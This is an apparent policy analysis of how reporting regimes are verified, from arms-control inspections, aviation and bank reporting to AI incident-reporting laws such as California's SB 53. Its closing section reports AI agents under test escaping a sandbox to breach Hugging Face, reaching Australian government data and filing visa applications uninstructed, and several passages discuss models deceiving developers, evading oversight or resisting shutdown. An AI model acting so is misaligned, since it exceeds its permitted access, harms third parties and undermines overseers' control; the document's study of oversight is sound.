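Independent evidence has the best record of the seven conditions. The IAEA's own samples contradicted North Korea's plutonium figures, and records of imported growth medium exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. Defectors revealed the Soviet programme, and a public-records request revealed the infections at Texas A&M.

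That record is partly circular, because a lie enters the record only when outside evidence exposes it. A better argument is that outside evidence seems necessary for trust because, without it, the recipient cannot tell a true report from a careful lie. Someone who had only the Soviet Union's biological forms, for example, could not have distinguished it from a country with nothing to hide.

Having evidence to check a report against is not sufficient, because someone must also have the job of comparing the two. Texas knew how much ammonium nitrate the depot at West held, but Homeland Security never compared the state's list with its own.

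That person may not need much expertise. The Sunshine Project, which had no laboratory and no right of entry, found infections at Texas A&M that federal inspectors had missed on a visit. Staff at the THORP reprocessing plant had both expertise and a confirmed discrepancy, but they explained the discrepancy away. Expertise is indispensable, though, when the evidence is technical. For example, an office without chemists might have learned nothing from North Korea's plutonium samples.

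### Access, counting and secrets

Inspectors with a right of access have often failed to detect false or incomplete reports. IAEA inspectors, for example, visited Iraq regularly but missed the secret enrichment there. Satellites and defectors have revealed sites that no inspector was allowed to enter.

Inspectors seem to need access to confirm a disputed declaration, but not to cast doubt on one. Without access, the IAEA could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, and the OPCW could not find Syria's undeclared bombs.

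Whether a report can be trusted depends mainly on whether a hidden activity would have to use something that leaves a record elsewhere. In Iraq, for example, inspectors could not count bacteria, so they traced growth medium instead. Counting also helps because it replaces a vague suspicion with a number, but a count covers only the property that someone measured. An inventory of vials, for instance, does not show whether they contain live spores.

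Protecting secrets may persuade an industry to accept inspectors, as it seems to have done with chemical companies, but it does not make any report more accurate. It also reduces scrutiny by outsiders like the Sunshine Project.

### Legal duty and punishment

Iraq, North Korea and Texas A&M all had legal duties to report and broke them. But the law still determines whom a regime covers, as the lapse of the chemical plant programme showed. Without a law, the recipient gets reports mainly from those who want to report, so a legal duty seems necessary for complete coverage, though it doesn't ensure honesty.

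Penalties are harder to assess from these six regimes, because a large penalty on paper may be small in practice. Syria's loss of its vote, for example, did Assad little harm. The effect of penalties on reports is clearer in American aviation and banking, which have taken nearly opposite approaches.

### Limited immunity for pilots

On 1 December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction at the same spot six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

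The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they distrusted the agency. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The number of reports rose about tenfold, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980).

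Anyone involved in aviation can report a hazard or a mistake. NASA removes the names and returns a time-stamped strip that proves the person filed. The FAA cannot use the report to punish anyone. It may still learn of the violation from another source, such as a controller who saw it, and record a finding. But under the current terms, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

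- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it

Reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the names still attached. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme for waivers. Pilots sometimes have to go to court over the conditions for a waiver. In *Richard L. Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (FindLaw), an appeals court overturned the refusal of a waiver to a pilot facing a 60-day suspension.

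A NASA official told Congress in 1979 that 70 percent of the reports contained information about human error, and that people admitted mistakes they would not tell others about. Langhorne Bond, who then ran the FAA, replied that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. If both figures are right, people reported their own errors less often than the 70 percent suggests.

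The best evidence that immunity encourages candour is an earlier FAA programme on near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the programme. The tenfold rise in 1976 is weaker evidence. Eisenbraun traces the FAA's decision to waive discipline to a 1975 circular, so the waiver seems to have come before NASA began receiving reports. If it did, the change of recipient and the aviation organisations' new support probably explain more of the rise than immunity does.

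Immunity also limited enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and said the waiver had blocked another 116. A congressman who examined the claim found that in about 28 percent of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. Bond proposed ending the waiver, and in 1979 the two sides compromised by limiting a report's protection, which had covered everyone involved in an incident, to the person who filed it.

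Limited immunity was evidently enough to keep reports coming after the waiver was narrowed. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change. It was expected to receive more than 100,000 in 2023 (General Aviation News, *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023*, 2023), and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Some of the growth came about because people can now file online and organisations can send NASA copies of their internal reports.

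The reports no longer carry names, so outsiders cannot question the people who filed them. Bond complained that the information was old and unverified. But some hazards can be checked without knowing who reported them. A pilot near Las Vegas reported that a controller had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA, which had already received a similar report, told the FAA. The FAA could compare the altitudes with a map, and it changed its procedures.

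A missing vial is different because investigators need to know which laboratory to search. Theft is also a crime, so the aviation rules would not protect the thief's identity. The aviation model is better suited to near misses, such as a worn seal on a safety cabinet. It could supplement mandatory reports, as the FAA's programme already does in aviation.

### Banks that report almost everything

American banks must report suspicious-looking transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of these suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which cover large cash transactions whether or not they look suspicious. Forvis Mazars'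 *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year. The three-month shift seems too short to explain the gap, so the two sources may count reports differently.

FinCEN issued more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases that year. Filing a report costs a bank far less, although banks and FinCEN disagree about how long it takes. Banks told their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, that each report takes 21.41 hours on average, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours (Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*).

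Suppose a report takes a bank 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $2,000. If not filing carries even a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 million penalty, its expected cost is $10,000, so the bank will file even when it thinks the customer is almost certainly innocent. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* calls this defensive filing and attributes it mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners. An investigator quoted there said that nothing stands out as important when everything is treated that way.

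Nobody seems to know what share of the reports is used. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, tried to find out in 2018. It says in *Getting to Effectiveness* that banks in its study filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017, and that about 4 percent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The true figure could be higher, because the group wants lighter rules and a bank may not hear about an investigator who reads its report and asks for nothing further.

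FinCEN's own numbers are more favourable, but most of them measure the share of investigations linked to filings. At the criminal branch of the tax service, 11.7 percent of new investigations in fiscal 2025 began with a bank filing. At the FBI, 38.8 percent of active investigations into complex financial crime had links to one. These figures show that the database is useful, but not how many reports it took to make it useful. Subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, roughly 0.4 percent of those filed. Other agencies also use the database, so this is not the overall rate.

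GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of the currency transaction reports in FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023, but that figure doesn't directly measure their use of suspicious activity reports. *GAO: Make FinCEN Data Available to Financial Institutions* (Baumann, 2022) reports that when GAO asked for better data on suspicious activity reports, FinCEN said it couldn't provide a full picture because it was unsure how other agencies used them.

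An unread report can still be useful, because an investigator may search for the customer's name years later. But if the reports are meant to stop an attack, someone has to notice them when they arrive. When filers face a heavy penalty for failing to report and almost none for reporting needlessly, they can submit more accurate reports than anyone can act on. The FBI could have the same problem with DNA orders if screeners send it every match.

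### What do comparisons of treaties add?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements for lessons that might apply to AI: the IAEA, the OPCW, the biological weapons treaty, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. It describes each one's purpose, powers and governance, and at least one case of suspected non-compliance.

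The argument that verification is essential relies mainly on comparing the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which provide for inspections, with the biological weapons treaty, which does not. The Soviet biological weapons programme went undetected under that treaty. But inspected states such as Iran have also hidden programmes, which weakens the comparison.

New START, the last of the START treaties, had inspections, data exchanges and a joint commission for disputes. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could fully check the other any longer. The table does not capture that verification depended on Russia's continuing consent. Wasil and colleagues point out that treaties can give members reasons to stay, such as the help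 the IAEA and the OPCW offer with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines what treaties say about inspection, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. In treaties between two countries, 95 percent of the inspection arrangements had the countries inspect each other. In treaties with many members, 47.4 percent of the arrangements used inspectors from an international institution.

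Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another. Examples of remote monitoring include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits to investigate anomalies.

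The ratio may understate how much countries that inspect each other also monitor from a distance. Satellites are a form of remote monitoring, but the study appears to count them separately, and all ten clauses in the database that protect such national surveillance come from two-country treaties. More importantly, the database records what treaties provide for, so it cannot show whether remote monitoring made declarations more truthful.

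The study also claims that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful patron. Nobody has requested one under the chemical treaty against any country, with or without a patron, so its record can't be used to test the claim.

### How much can six regimes show?

The table covers only six regimes, too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, which can combine in 128 ways if each is either present or absent. The conditions also tend to occur together. The nuclear and chemical treaties have nearly all of them and the biological forms have almost none, so the comparison cannot show which missing condition did the most to reduce trust in the forms. The regimes are also not independent of each other, since the OPCW was modelled on the IAEA.

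A condition is called "necessary" here if there is good reason to expect reports to be untrustworthy without it and none of the cases contradicts that reason. Independent evidence, and someone responsible for comparing it with the report, meet this standard for every regime in the table. Access is necessary for settling disputes, and legal force is necessary for covering those who would rather not report. There is a weaker case that countability, protection of secrets and heavy penalties are necessary, although a particular regime may need one of them. A recipient with no power to punish helps with voluntary reports of mistakes, but it cannot replace an inspector when the reporter may be hiding a weapons programme.

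### Would the honest reporters have complied anyway?

A sceptic could argue that none of these conditions explains the successes. On this view, states that want to comply join treaties, accept inspectors and report truthfully, while states that want to cheat stay out or lie. Inspections would then accompany honest reporting without causing it.

Syria is good evidence for this explanation. Assad's government and its successor faced the same treaty and the same inspectors, but only the successor began correcting the declaration. In South Africa, too, a change of mind came before the fuller report, as the country opened its records after it had given up its bombs.

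The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is good evidence that institutional conditions affect how truthful reports are, even when willingness to comply is similar. Random assignment should have made the two groups of plants about equally willing to comply, yet the independently paid auditors reported more truthfully. In aviation, many of the same people who had ignored the FAA's reporting programme in 1975 reported to NASA a year later.

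A state's willingness to comply may determine whether its report is true, while institutional conditions determine whether the recipient can tell. North Korea did not want to comply, and inspection did not make it report honestly, but the IAEA's samples showed that its report was false. South Africa wanted to comply and could convince others of this because inspectors could check its enrichment plant's records.

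To separate the effect of checks from the effect of willingness, researchers would need to change the checks while willingness stays the same. American officials could place secret test orders with a random sample of DNA suppliers, including some that never seek certification, before and after the new policy takes effect. If only the certified suppliers improve, the policy may have helped mainly those that already wanted to screen.

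The chemical plant programme lapsed in July 2023, which allows another test of whether inspections keep plants secure. Before then, more than a third of inspections found at least one security gap. If Congress revives the programme, inspectors could revisit a random sample of the same plants. Finding gaps at a much larger share of them would suggest that the inspections had mattered. If the share were still near one-third, that would suggest most plants look after their security without being watched.

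Nobody can assign inspectors to countries at random, so the most informative cases are the very few states that did not want to comply but had to accept inspectors anyway. Iraq's admissions about its biological weapons suggest that strong checks can extract at least part of the truth from an unwilling government, although a defection helped.

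## What must AI developers report to governments?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. For those 15 months the United States had a federal reporting duty written for AI developers. Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The company had to describe:

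- its training plans, and how it protected the training from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, such as help with making a biological weapon

Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent. If a developer rented its computers, the government could have compared the developer's report with the cluster owner's.

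The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Anyone who wilfully refused to answer risked a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had meant the law for steel and munitions shortages, and had never voted on safety tests for software.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also receives the phosgene declarations, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the bureau of any qualifying work planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

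The order mainly produced declarations. It set no deadline for reporting a dangerous capability that a company discovered between reports. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed an early-warning system to fill that gap. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous dual-use capabilities to a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence. The idea came from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the software maker before they publish it. Other proposals that year called for developers to share safety information with one another and with outside experts, as well as with governments.

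### The laws that replaced the order

California passed the first American law on the subject, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which will require audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

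| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; some duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers of such models | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident; an assessment of risk from internal use | A safety incident | Reaching the threshold; a serious incident |
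| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; every three months for internal use | 72 hours | Two weeks for the threshold; 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Publicity | Reports confidential; anonymized yearly summary | Yearly report by the office | Reports confidential; public list of the models |
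| Power to verify | No inspections or audits | Oversight office | Can demand documents and test the model |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 has separate rules for ordinary risk information and for incidents. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a model, a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

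A company may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it, so a report due at release would come too late to reveal a danger in that period. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and notifies the office in writing. The office has no stated right to see the full assessment.

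The EU requires notice earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of using 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. But the EU act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to models used only in-house.

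The EU act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

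Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and persuade the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce the risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order changes. But the act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident, and the fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

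China's rules have a different purpose. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration, along with a security assessment that deals largely with banned content. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Most must do so within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. An AI company would have to report a large data breach under these rules, but they contain no general duty to report that a model showed a dangerous ability in a test.

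### What counts as an incident in California?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights in a way "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", under conditions discussed below

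If a foreign government stole the weights of a model that can help design a virus, this definition would not require the developer to tell California until the theft led to an injury. Under the EU's code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days.

The term "catastrophic risk" narrows the definition further. The act defines it as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Read literally, this excludes a cyberattack that costs $900 million and injures nobody. A lawyer could argue that harm of the right type counts even below the limits, but the plain wording would support a developer that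 preferred not to report.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. But the developer decides whether the risk has materially increased. The clause also doesn't cover a model that deceives its users or attacks another company without deceiving its own developer. California officials said that the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

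These limits also weaken the 24-hour deadline, which applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone has already been hurt, so in those cases a report made under the 24-hour deadline can only warn of further victims.

The act's chapter on whistleblowers defines these incidents slightly more widely, so that the theft of weights also counts if it damages property. The wider definition only helps to determine which employees get the chapter's special protection, and doesn't add to what developers must report. The protection covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. They may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk endangers the public or that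 their employer has broken the act. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California will review some of the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review is meant to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The list doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the review could change which companies report without changing what they report.

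In August 2026, OpenAI called for an amendment to California's law that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These would include conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring matters because the 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident, and large developers currently decide in their own frameworks how to look for incidents.

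### Trust, and how much verification?

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ronald Reagan often used the phrase in arms talks with the Soviet Union that led to a treaty with on-site inspections.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Companies also hold much of the expertise. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

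Governments have good reason to start with reports, because a duty to disclose works even when the state doesn't yet know which practices are best. If a legislator had fixed the details of safety testing in 2025, many of them would probably have been wrong by late 2026.

But the argument depends on checking, and SB 53 provides little of it. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a laboratory, test a model or order an audit. An earlier draft included audits, which would have begun in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The legislature dropped them before passing the bill.

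*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is right about routine checks, but whistleblowers can provide strong independent evidence, as they did about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General can therefore sue a developer that makes such a statement in a report, if he finds out that it is false.

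The Carnegie report concedes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The report is well informed but hardly detached. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California report that proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic, and another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

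The penalty does not make up for the lack of checks. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California can fine, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that don't. SB 53 therefore adds little to F in the inequality for firms, the loss a firm faces if it is caught not reporting. Apart from protecting insiders, it also does little to raise p, the chance of being caught.

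The EU has much stronger formal powers. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a €600 million fine. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so there is little record yet of how it uses these powers. Illinois's audits could also provide independent evidence, but the experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat found that an auditor's reliability depends on who chooses and pays them.

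On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous model behaviour. A September 2026 explainer on the news site CNA listed other laws that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws require notice when personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads the public about its safeguards. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone if there is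 no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

The bill closest to the 2024 proposals is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the House on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered, instead of relying on a fixed amount of computing power. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report, and could add information later. According to the press release in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, they would have to report:

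- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them
- capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of stronger AI by itself
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

None of these requires an injury, so the theft that California leaves out would be reportable within a week. The bill would also give Commerce, which receives the reports, 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious ones. Few of the regimes described so far set a deadline for the recipient.

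A lot would depend on the thresholds Commerce set. Developers run tests to find out whether a model will resist shutdown, and if each case of resistance in those tests counted as an attempt, the department could receive a flood of reports on staged behaviour. If it required proof of serious risk, developers could again keep quiet while they debated whether they had proof.

The bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire with the present Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Several other proposals are in the same position:

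- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations. Their draft of June included incident reporting and independent audits, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.
- A draft in the Senate would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
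- S. 5601 would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report acute national security risks within 72 hours and recertify their security information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company could avoid the duty by giving up the contracts.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but President Trump could veto any bill that passes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what Democrats will do about AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

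The executive branch has meanwhile relied on requests. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance, which defines an incident much more broadly than California does. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The event doesn't count if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The guidance also invites reports of near misses and asks companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, which would give investigators more reliable evidence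 than the company's recollection.

### Is the burden too great?

Opponents of state laws often argue that compliance will slow the industry down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and very few of the 131 that the group counted as enacted in 2025 deal with reports from frontier developers.

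Reporting an incident in California takes little paperwork. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Monitoring models and paying lawyers to decide what is reportable cost more. Those costs could be heavy for a start-up, but few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

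A wider definition of what developers must report would include near misses, which would add to the recipient's workload. The volume of bank reports overwhelms the people who read them, but there are so few frontier developers that a modest expert staff could probably read everything they sent.

### Who gets to see the reports?

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. It also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone reproduce the escape.

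However, outsiders lose the tool that the Sunshine Project used to expose the infections at Texas A&M. From 1 January 2027, the state will publish an anonymized, aggregate summary of the incidents each year. That summary may contain very little because there are so few developers and the definition is so narrow.

Companies worry that their reports will be used against them. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. SB 53 keeps the report from the general public but does not bar its use against the company. Limited protection from such use, like that given to pilots who report to NASA, would probably bring in more reports of AI near misses. The public would have to give up too much, however, if that protection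 also covered incidents that have killed people.

### Do the state laws conflict?

A developer can meet both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline by reporting an incident within 72 hours, and California lets it amend the report later. Different definitions cause more trouble, because lawyers must judge the same event against each one before the deadline. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, raised this problem at a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his examples of contradictory duties came from online age checks, and we can learn little about incident reports from those.

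The Trump administration has tried to stop states from passing more AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that a bill requiring incident reports within 15 days was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

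Congress could override the state laws, and how it does so matters more for reporting than the number of forms. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. The bill introduced in July would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan's office released a summary that changes the clause to set a federal minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Schruers wants one national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve direct contradictions.

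A federal ceiling on state reporting duties would make sense if the federal duty were at least as strong as the state ones. If Congress overrode the states first and worked out the federal rules later, governments would receive fewer reports in the meantime. California's SB 53 already contains a milder remedy for duplication. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then meets California's incident-reporting duty by following it, even if the reports go only to the federal government. A developer that breaks the standard also breaks California law, so a voluntary federal document could become enforceable against any company that chose it.

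## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about these duties?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task with many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents escaped and, by OpenAI's account, went to Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

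The damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Two other cases became public later. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained access to data from Services Australia, which pays welfare and health benefits, and from three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data. In the other case, an Anthropic model being tested filled in 20 visa applications on a public State Department web page. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems, according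 to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

| | Hugging Face breach | Australian portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | 9–13 July | June | One in May, 19 in August |
| The developer knew | After Hugging Face told it, and by 21 July | August | Late September |
| The developer told a government | OpenAI says it did, but gave no date | Mid-September (accounts differ on the day) | By mid-October |
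| The public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Date unclear, but by 16 November | October |

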